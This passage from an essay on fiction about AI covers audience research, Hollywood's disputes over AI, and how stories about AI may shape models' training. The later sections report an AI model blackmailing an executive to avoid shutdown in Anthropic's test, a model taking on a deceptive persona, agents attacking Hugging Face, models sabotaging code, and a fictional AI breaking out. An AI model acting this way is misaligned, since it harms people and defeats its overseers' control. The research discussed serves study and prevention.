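An experiment can separate the effect of a story from the tastes of the people who choose it, but Pintér found few experiments on AI fiction and no long-term studies. Some of the experiments he describes are weak. In one from 2024, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots, and nearly half then considered a takeover by technology realistic. Nobody had asked them beforehand, so they may already have thought so. An American study from 2021, by James Bingaman and colleagues, found that support for AI depended on whether people read about it as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The materials included pictures from films, but seeing a picture is very different from watching a two-hour story.

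*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best recent experiment, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. In the experiment, 718 Americans read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests what to watch next. Half of the versions used phrases such as "how they think", and the other half replaced these with plainer words such as "mechanisms". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as blame for accidents, the loss of human control and the replacement of doctors.

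The human-like wording made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. If Hou and colleagues are right, advisers doing portrayal correction would do better to work on the plot than to persuade writers not to have characters say that an AI "wants" something.

A further 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if reading had changed people's views than if it hadn't. For safety testing, the figure was about 37. Bayes factors don't measure how far views moved.

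The result for loss of control, the subject closest to AI catastrophe, was inconclusive. The group was small, and participants answered different questions on that subject before and after reading. The analysis of this group also compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

Hoes and Gilardi give a better idea of the size of the effect. Their headlines about existential risk moved ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A film might have a larger effect, because viewers spend two hours caring about the characters and may not stop to argue, or a smaller one, because they know the story is made up.

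### What *The Day After Tomorrow* did

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after the 2004 release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a big disaster film in which global warming brings on a new ice age within days. Of those who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers also expected worse effects, were more willing to act, and differed from non-viewers in how they said they would vote for president that year.

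Leiserowitz's survey does not prove that the film changed votes, though people sometimes cite it as proof. He adjusted for differences such as politics, but viewers had chosen to buy a ticket, and no adjustment can remove every difference between them and people who stayed at home. He asked about voting intentions in early summer and did not find out what anyone did in November. About one adult in ten saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point.

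Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British filmgoers before and after they saw the same film. The viewers came out more anxious about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. This is probably the best evidence for the Terminator complaint, although the film was about climate rather than AI. An exaggerated disaster can apparently raise concern while making disaster seem less likely. Surveys that measure only concern, as most polls on AI do, would miss the second effect.

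### Whether a new story can displace an old one

Supporters of portrayal correction need a new story to replace the old one, as well as evidence that the old one misleads people. Research on misinformation suggests that a replacement can help. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports of a warehouse fire, one of which blamed flammable materials in a cupboard. A later report said that the cupboard had been empty, but many readers went on using the materials to explain the fire. They did so much less when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson.

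By this reasoning, telling people that real AI is nothing like *The Terminator* does little good, because it takes away their explanation without replacing it. A film about the hospital would give them another one. But readers in the experiment had held the wrong explanation for only a few minutes, whereas many viewers have known about killer robots since childhood and will keep seeing them. Pintér describes a study of the New York Times from 1986 to 2016 in which the link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. He suspects that *Terminator 2* was the reason, which would mean that one hit film can revive an old story.

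In Budapest, using AI tools weakened the films' influence on students more than any story had. Students in the second round of interviews had used ChatGPT and similar tools, and they relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Vicsek and Pinter report that some found films less convincing after using AI, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so well. A corrective film may therefore work best if it starts from something viewers have seen a real system do.

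A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would assign people at random to watch two films a week apart:

| Group | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unrelated drama | Unrelated drama |
| B | Killer robot film | Unrelated drama |
| C | Unrelated drama | Film about misalignment without malice |
| D | Killer robot film | Film about misalignment without malice |

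Researchers would question all participants before the first film, after the second and again three months later. Participants should say how worried they are, how likely they think a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and where AI ranks among the problems they want politicians to deal with. They could also explain in their own words how an AI system might do serious harm. Raters who didn't know which films each participant had seen could then check whether the explanations depended on the AI feeling hatred or being conscious. Participants could also read a news report about a helpful system that hides its failures from inspectors, and say whether it worried them.

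If group B came out less worried than group A, or thought catastrophe less likely, the Terminator complaint would be right. Group C's results would show whether viewers learn anything from the new film. To test for displacement, researchers would check whether group D, three months later, explains the danger as group C does or as group B does. Some people might give both explanations, and that could be enough, because a viewer can remember Skynet and still be suspicious of a waiting list that shrinks too fast.

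A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation is small but worth having, and researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. If a third of participants dropped out before the last round, researchers would have to recruit about 2,400 in total. Everyone in the experiment would already know about killer robots, so group B's results would measure the effect of one more such film rather than a lifetime of them. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a task they expected to take an hour. At that rate, paying 2,400 people to watch four hours of films would cost about $160,000, which is less than the Future of Life Institute's grant for its AI Narrative Project.

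## The film industry's own stake in AI

John August, the screenwriter who had Joyner on his podcast in 2022 to talk about climate change, co-chaired the Writers Guild of America (WGA) committee that agreed a new contract with the studios in 2026 (WGA, 2026). The WGA is the union for American screenwriters, and AI was one of the subjects under negotiation.

Joyner never had to talk to writers about something that threatened their pay. Climate change does affect Hollywood, most obviously when fires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles in January 2025, but it doesn't compete with screenwriters for work. The studios didn't sell petrol either. NBC would have had the nearest thing to a conflict of interest, because General Electric, which makes gas turbines, owned it for more than two decades. But General Electric sold the last of its stake in 2013, six years before Good Energy began. An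 AI adviser, by contrast, meets writers who expect AI to take their work and whose employers may be using the technology or even selling it.

### What writers and actors want

More than 11,000 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. ChatGPT had been out for five months when the strike began, and a history of the strike from Queen Mary University of London quotes a recollection that AI went "from nobody talking about it to everyone talking about it". According to Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, studios were already giving more work to fewer writers, and the guild feared AI would make this worse. Snow (2026) recalls in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that the studios wanted the right to feed scripts into AI models that could write drafts or edit human ones. They also wanted to scan background actors and reuse their likenesses indefinitely.

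Much of the dispute was about definitions. Studios generally pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio that could hand a writer a chatbot's draft might pay only for the rewrite. The 2023 contract prevented this by establishing that AI cannot count as a "writer" and that its output is not "literary material" (DLA Piper, 2023). Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to.

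The guild got much less on training data, the material AI models learn from. Under the 2026 contract, studios that want to license scripts for training commercial AI systems must first meet the guild, which can then try to negotiate payment. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios refused to set any payment in advance, saying none of them was about to sign such a deal. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary fairly light on AI. Members still approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until May 2030. Actors ratified their own four-year deal in June with 91% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

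British writers have concentrated on copyright. In March 2026 the government backed away from a rule that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain called this a win in Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026), and accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft". Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and other actors signed an open letter in November that used the same phrase. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) says the actors also want legal protection against digital copies of themselves.

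The guild's president, Jack Thorne, gave a speech on AI at London's Southbank Centre on 13 September 2026. Thorne co-wrote *Adolescence*, a 2025 drama about a boy accused of murdering a classmate. It provoked so much argument about what boys see online that the prime minister at the time backed showing it in schools. Thorne therefore has good evidence that fiction can change a debate about technology, but his speech was about the survival of his own trade. Woodley (2026) reports it for the guild in *‘Writers are facing our moment of enclosure’*, a title that compares writers to the villagers who lost their common land when landowners fenced it off. According to Southbank Centre's *Jack Thorne* (2026), he planned to ask whether AI could ever be an ethical choice for a writer, and how copyright might protect newcomers as well as the people at the top. WGGB's *Writers and AI* says he called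 for urgent action from the new prime minister.

A group of filmmakers launched the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025, and its membership is broader than any one union's. Its founders include Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Jonathan Wang, the film's producer. The coalition wants consent and payment for the use of people's work, help for those who lose their jobs, and guardrails against deepfakes and other misuse, though it doesn't reject AI altogether. Losing control of AI is not one of its main themes, but people defending their livelihoods can also take an interest in catastrophe. Kwan and Wang produced *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which a director who is about to become a father asks researchers and company heads whether AI will kill everyone.

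### What the studios want

Studios own most of the scripts that AI companies train on, which gives them a reason to fight those companies, but they also hope AI will make films cheaper. In a December 2024 letter, the WGA asked studios to "come off the sidelines" and sue. The letter went to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon MGM, according to IBC. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The partnership ended within months because OpenAI shut Sora down. Lionsgate had made a deal with the AI company Runway in 2024 to train a model on its films.

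Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026) describes partnerships with start-ups that the industry discusses more and more openly, while insisting that the creative process will stay the same. Some producers are enthusiastic. Woods (2026), in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, accepts that artists have legitimate worries about consent and pay, but compares AI to sound and digital cameras and asks what it could put on screen that nobody could film before.

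Amazon and Apple have a more direct interest. Amazon has owned MGM since 2022, has put billions of dollars into Anthropic and builds its own AI models. Apple makes films and television series, and sells phones with AI built in. Paramount is connected to AI through family. David Ellison, who runs the company, is the son of Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which rents out data centres to AI companies. In Britain, the BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, is a former Google executive. C21Media's *Russell T Davies rebukes BBC chief Matt Brittin for ‘clumsy’ comments* (2026) reports a quarrel that began when Brittin said he had been impressed by AI-generated episodes of *Doctor Who*, which Davies used to run.

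#### The Kennedy talks

Some of the industry's most powerful people have been discussing AI in private since November 2023, just after the strikes. Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *E.T.* and a former president of Lucasfilm, organised the meetings together with Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute. The meetings became publicly known in August 2026, after an event for about 120 people. The Ankler's *First Look* says studio executives, actors, Oscar-winning filmmakers and technologists took part. Mira Lane, the Google vice president who also judged the Future Vision XPRIZE, was among them.

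The group's first paper argues that "AI" has come to mean too many things, and sorts its uses in finished footage into three kinds:

- Tools already built into editing software, which remove noise or erase a stunt performer's wires.
- "Human generative workflows", in which artists might train a small model on their own paintings, paint over whatever it gets wrong, and train it again.
- Footage that a machine generates from a prompt, with no close human control.

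According to the paper, copyright is likely to cover the first two but not the third. This gives studios a commercial reason to keep artists in charge, because a film that anyone may copy is hard to sell. The paper's main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short animated film that about 45 people made with help from Google DeepMind.

Kennedy's group deliberately left out training data, consent and what happens to people who lose their jobs, which are most of what the unions are fighting about. Its paper also does not discuss how films portray AI. The talks matter to AI advocates mainly because of who attended. Lane pointed out that the institute's board includes the heads of the big studios and all the guilds, so a single meeting can reach people whom an adviser might otherwise spend years trying to see. Google was represented at the meetings. The Ankler names nobody from an AI safety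 group, though it wasn't allowed to publish the full list of participants.

### Whether any of this has changed a script

There seems to be no public evidence that a studio has changed a drama about AI to protect its AI business. The closest case is a factual programme, the comedian Jon Stewart's current affairs show, which he and Apple ended in 2023 after disagreements. According to the New York Times, these included disagreements over his plans to cover China and AI. Stewart later said that Apple had asked him not to interview Lina Khan, then head of an American competition regulator, and had objected to comedy about AI. In a much smaller example from fiction, the director Rian Johnson said in 2020 that Apple lets filmmakers use iPhones on screen but doesn't let villains have them.

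Technology companies also seem to tolerate unflattering fiction. Apple makes *Severance*, a series about a sinister corporation that divides its employees' memories in two. Amazon MGM released *Mercy* (2026), in which a detective has 90 minutes to convince an AI judge that he didn't kill his wife. The judge and the detective end up working together, but films about mismatched partners usually end that way, so the ending is weak evidence that Amazon's investments in AI influenced the film.

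The lack of examples is only weak reassurance. Executives give notes on scripts in private, and an idea that a studio turns down leaves no altered script to find. A writer hoping to sell a series to Amazon might also cut a villain that is a cloud computing company before anyone objects. The sponsors of Google's AI on Screen and the Future Vision XPRIZE at least published what they wanted.

The writers' own interests have been clearest in the credits. *Heretic*, a 2024 horror film, ended with a statement that nobody had used generative AI to make it. The series *Pluribus* ended with "This show was made by humans". Both statements are about labour and are separate from the story.

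### Eager writers and narrower stories

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded several AI companies, spoke on a panel with Kwan and Wang at the Sundance Film Festival. Afterward, in *Why Hollywood Worries About AI*, he predicted that Hollywood's hostility to AI would lead its writers to write many more films like *The Terminator*. He regrets this because he thinks such films will slow the adoption of useful AI. Advocates who fear catastrophe might regret it too, since another film about a vengeful robot would not help them much.

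Writers' experience could also improve a story about misalignment. Those who have watched a studio shrink its writers' room will recognise the hospital manager who is delighted with a shorter waiting list. They know how it feels when a company brings in a system without asking the people who must work with it. Writers have also made powerful companies accept limits on AI, which very few other people have done. Good Energy had to persuade writers that climate change belonged in their scripts, whereas an AI adviser may find that the writers are already arguing about AI.

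However, the industry's argument about AI will probably be about jobs and copyright. September 2026 was a fair test, because Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put human extinction in the news. The Verge asked entertainment companies and unions about the warnings, in an article that Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026) quotes at length. Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and other companies did not respond. The actors' union and the Writers Guild of America East did, and entertainment unions urged the public to stay focused on what was already happening. The companies' silence doesn't prove much, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons. The unions had a reasonable point. The Verge noted that the AI tools film crews encounter don't seem as dangerous as the systems that alarmed Coxon.

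The trade press also moved the discussion away from extinction. On the weekend of Thorne's speech, the heads of AI companies warned that their technology could destroy humanity. Barmack (2026), in *What Happens When AI Goes Rogue Inside Netflix, Disney and Paramount?*, told film executives that AI might first release their movie without them. Cheng, writing for another trade outlet, thought the talk of extinction should lead to a discussion of regulation. The Stage reports a University of Cambridge study in which the warning of "potential existential disruption" refers to Britain's creative industries.

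AI companies could meet the unions' main demands without making AI any safer. If OpenAI had paid for every script it used, its agents would presumably still have attacked Hugging Face. A drama about a screenwriter who loses her job to a chatbot would teach viewers no more about misalignment than one about a call-centre worker who loses hers, and some viewers might suspect Hollywood of promoting its own interests.

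On the evidence so far, the film industry's stake in AI seems more likely to distort its stories about AI than to make it eager to produce the ones advocates want. But most of that evidence comes from statements by unions, whose job is to protect their members' pay, and individual writers may have other interests. James Cameron, for example, worries most about AI weapons that fight too fast for any human to step in and calm things down, according to PC Gamer's *Terminator creator James Cameron says AI isn't going to take over Hollywood*. He has also sat on the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, so a financial interest in AI has not kept him quiet about its dangers.

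Job losses in Los Angeles make it harder to get a hearing for any other concern. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy reports that the county has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022. Much of this has causes other than AI, such as the end of the streaming boom and productions moving to places with better tax breaks, but people who are out of work may not care how much AI contributed. An adviser would be wise to know the terms of the 2026 contract before the first meeting, and would probably not get a second one after bringing a guide drafted by a chatbot. It would also be wise to say early on who is paying. That could be awkward because Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, but a writer who discovers this alone may draw the worst conclusion.

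### Slow films and a fast subject

A feature film often takes three years or more to get from an idea to a cinema. *The Creator* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* seemed very topical when they came out in 2023, but this was luck, because most of the filming was done before ChatGPT existed. A writer who started a satire about Hollywood in December 2025 might well have included an executive who was excited about Sora, and would have had to rewrite the character by the spring.

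Climate scripts stay accurate for much longer than scripts about AI. When the air conditioning failed in *Grey's Anatomy*, the doctor's remark about the overheated Earth was true, and it will remain so for decades. Old details about AI can be misleading as well as embarrassing. A detective in a film might spot a fake photograph because the woman in it has six fingers. This was a useful clue when early image generators struggled with hands, but a viewer who relies on it now will trust fakes that have the right number of fingers.

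Advisers can reduce the problem by steering writers away from product names and from anything AI currently does badly. The hospital story should age slowly, because a more capable system would only be better at shortening the list. If an AI character has no body, an actor can re-record its lines in an afternoon a few weeks before release. Television is also quicker than film. *South Park* broadcast an episode about ChatGPT in March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot appeared. The small additions to existing series that Good Energy prefers therefore suit AI better than a blockbuster does, at least for speed.

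AI could also shorten the wait by speeding up the writing. C21Media's *Writing ‘due an AI update’ say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026) reports that the makers of Screenburn, a tool that promises good scripts within hours, told a television conference in December 2026 that writers should embrace it. An adviser who recommended it to guild members as a way to avoid dated scripts would be recommending a method they went on strike to stop.

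### Ticket sales

Studios will want to know whether films about dangerous AI make money, and recent ones have had very mixed results. The figures below are approximate, and studios' reports of their own costs are not always reliable.

| Film | Cost, millions of dollars | Worldwide ticket sales, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| *M3GAN* (released in most countries in 2023) | 12 | 180 |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) | 290 | 570 |
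| *The Creator* (2023) | 80 | 104 |
| *Afraid* (2024) | 12 | 13 |
| *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) | 15 to 25 | 39 |
| *Tron: Ares* (2025) | 180 or more | 142 |

Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so a film needs to sell tickets worth about twice its production cost to recover that cost, and more to cover advertising. By this measure, only *M3GAN* was clearly a success.

These films differ in so many ways that the table supports almost no conclusion about AI as a subject, though an executive could use it to argue that audiences are tired of AI. People went to *Dead Reckoning* to see Tom Cruise ride a motorcycle off a cliff, and nine days after it opened it had to compete with *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer*. *Tron: Ares* was an expensive sequel in a series that had never been hugely popular. Ticket sales also leave out streaming, where many people first see such films.

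*M3GAN* and *Afraid* make the best comparison. Blumhouse made both for about $12 million each, and both are about an AI that looks after a family's children and goes much too far, but *M3GAN* grossed about fourteen times as much. *M3GAN* also comes closer to misalignment than most robot films. The doll's maker tells her to protect a girl from physical and emotional harm, and she starts by killing a neighbour's dog that has bitten the child. For its first hour, the most profitable film in the table is about a machine doing what somebody asked, though purists could object that the doll turns spiteful later on.

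## Stories about AI as training data for AI

AI models have probably learned from *M3GAN*, or at least from the summaries, reviews and jokes that people posted about it. Some researchers suspect that training on stories in which AI turns on people makes real AI systems a little more likely to do so. Climate advocates never had to consider this kind of risk, because a film about a hurricane can't strengthen the next hurricane.

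### How a story could influence a model

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict well, the model has to learn how different kinds of people and characters behave, so that it can continue a detective story or a legal letter. Some of the text is about AI, including novels, plot summaries, research papers and forum posts, and much of that shows AI systems lying, resisting shutdown or rebelling.

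In the next stage, post-training, the company trains the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant. Post-training can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may act the way AIs usually do in the text it was trained on.

Models can apply a description of an AI to themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic found a more worrying case while training Claude 4, which sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because its training data included transcripts from that research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. This case provides little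 evidence about films, however, because the transcripts came from experiments.

### From a short story to a research proposal

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the AI essayist Gwern Branwen, describes how reading about a fictional AI could change a real one's behaviour. A researcher leaves an AI called HQU training overnight. Censors have removed politically sensitive terms from its training data, but not the word "paperclip", and HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. It notices that Clippy's situation matches its own and puts the chance that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001%. But it also calculates that Clippy would earn enormous rewards by taking over the world, so even this small chance begins to shift its choices towards what Clippy would do. HQU then takes those choices as evidence that it is Clippy, and the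 probability climbs until it breaks out.

One reader on LessWrong found this mechanism very implausible but was still nervous that web crawlers could find Branwen's story. Another suggested filling the internet with stories about friendly AI, so that a future system would recognise itself in those instead. Somebody replied that this wouldn't have stopped HQU, which copies Clippy because Clippy's plan serves its goal. This is a good objection, because friendly stories might give a model a better role to play, but they would do much less about a system that already has a bad goal and finds a useful plan in a story. Branwen has since encouraged people to write with future models' training data in mind.

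Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed research on the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on small ones, and a large company to then try the remedies at full scale. Replying to a comment on the essay, he said he was most interested in adding gloomy text at random throughout pretraining data to see whether the effect stayed strong. He told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

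### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the one Turner wanted. The experiment compared four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

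One model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL, which cut about 9% of the text. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus AI-written documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus documents in which they behaved well. The added documents made up about 1% of the total and ranged from news articles and textbook chapters to science fiction and film plots.

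The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two sets of scenarios, thousands in total. Each scenario offered two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or to avoid shutdown. The first set resembled situations in the added documents, while the second covered topics that the researchers had written no documents about.

| What the model had read about AI | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
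|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose the harmful option less often, so what people have already written about AI seems to affect their choices. Adding stories of bad AI had much less effect, raising harmful choices by six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. The 51% rate of harmful choices is also close to the 50% expected from picking at random between two options.

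All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, against 9% for the model that had read good examples. The model that had read bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But bad examples added only near the end of pretraining left a lasting increase in harmful choices.

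Choosing an answer in a quiz is also very different from acting. These models were too weak to use tools or carry out a long plan, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version. Their post-training left out several methods that leading companies now use. The researchers also did not separate fiction from other writing about AI, so the improvement from filtering could have come from removing research papers and forum posts rather than fiction.

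### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic has said more than other developers about fiction as a cause of bad behaviour in AI, based mainly on a test of Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the test, in which Claude monitored the email of an invented company and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude often responded with blackmail. In May 2026, Anthropic said it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026).

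The company's researchers were more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, whereas in the test the model used tools and acted by itself. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on its expectations of AI, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was slipping out of the character it had been taught.

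To change those expectations, they trained models on fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. Training on these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers.

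Another method seems to have worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The set-ups differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, if a few million words of thoughtful advice can have this effect, developers don't need to wait for film and television writers to create better-behaved AI characters.

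Neither result proves that science fiction caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) makes this objection at length, using "hyperstition" for the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it. The essay and its author's replies to readers suggest instead that Claude may have learned from stories about human blackmailers, since the scenario includes an affair and a deadline, as a thriller would, or that its later training may have given it a weak drive for power. Silicon Canals, a technology site, had reported that science fiction was a proven cause, but corrected the article in October 2026.

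Researchers could test these explanations by removing fiction about AI from one model's training data, removing a similar amount of fiction about human blackmail and revenge from another's, and giving both the same test. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to think that fiction contributed, but nobody knows how much. Models also misbehave in ways that owe little to famous films. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

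*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman. A model that thinks of itself as a chatbot can draw on millions of dull, harmless conversations with chatbots, but until very recently nearly everything written about superhuman AI was fiction or a warning.

### What users bring to a conversation

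If a story influences a model during training, every user gets the altered model, including people who have never seen a film about AI. People sometimes confuse this with the finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab that users who expect a manipulative chatbot tend to get one. In that case, the story influences the person but leaves the model unchanged for the next user.

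Scientific American describes a similar result from Catherine Clarke, a cultural historian, and Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, who asked a chatbot to continue a story. The chatbot wrote flat prose when given crude instructions and improved when the instructions were more careful. Pat Pataranutaporn, a co-author of the Media Lab study, wants more hopeful science fiction. His finding supports the need for it only with respect to how people talk to chatbots, and a user can avoid the problem by being polite.

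### One script among trillions of words

A single film adds almost nothing to a model's training data. In their experiment, Tice and colleagues added roughly 5.5 billion tokens of documents about bad AI. If a film script has about 30,000 tokens, that equals 180,000 scripts, or five times the number of films in the Norman Lear Center's database. A hit film also produces a great deal of discussion, but even ten thousand articles of a thousand tokens each would be less than a five-hundredth of what the researchers added, and commercial models are trained on far more text than theirs were.

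Developers also choose their models' training data. They can filter out stories about evil AI, or label them as bad examples so that the model learns to tell the difference. They can also add good examples, which worked better than filtering in an experiment by Tice and colleagues. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining still worked. This slightly lowered the models' average scores on general tests, by two to four percentage points.

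Filtering also has a more basic limit, because a model that never read about Skynet could still learn from history that the powerful often overrun the weak. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that AI behaves badly in fiction for the same reason it would in reality, which is that power and survival help with almost any goal. If that is right, removing the stories would only delay the problem. In OpenAI's test, for example, impossible tasks gave agents a motive to attack Hugging Face.

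But people who never hear how AI could go wrong can't ask for rules against it. A story that warns a million viewers while adding one part in many millions to a model's training data is worth telling. Turner doesn't want anyone to keep quiet either. He added a notice to his essay telling readers to "intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and doubted that self-censorship would make a noticeable difference. If a company believes that such stories make its models dangerous and trains on them anyway, it is responsible for the result.

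### Whether stories about good AI would help

Stories in which AI behaves well seem to improve models, but this is a weak reason to commission films. Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to write about 12,000 stories for one experiment, and Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents. A contest such as Blue Sky adds only a hundred or so entries, so the case for it has to rest on what it does for human audiences. Writers who went on strike partly over AI may also dislike being told that their scripts would make good training data.

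A writer who still wants to be careful could be vague about how engineers monitor an AI system. Researchers at Redwood Research and elsewhere worry that detailed accounts of security measures could help a model get around them. Published research contains far more of this detail than any thriller, but keeping the dialogue vague doesn't harm the story.

The experiments also hint at which good examples work. Many of the helpful documents in Tice and colleagues' work showed an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, and the stories from Anthropic's researchers narrated the character's reasons. A story about a perfectly obedient machine that is never tempted would probably teach a model less, and it would bore an audience. In the hospital story, the waiting-list system might realize it could meet its target by removing patients who miss a call, and tell the nurse this instead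 of removing them. The manager, who had promised the board a shorter list, could then ask her to switch on the option the system had declined to use.
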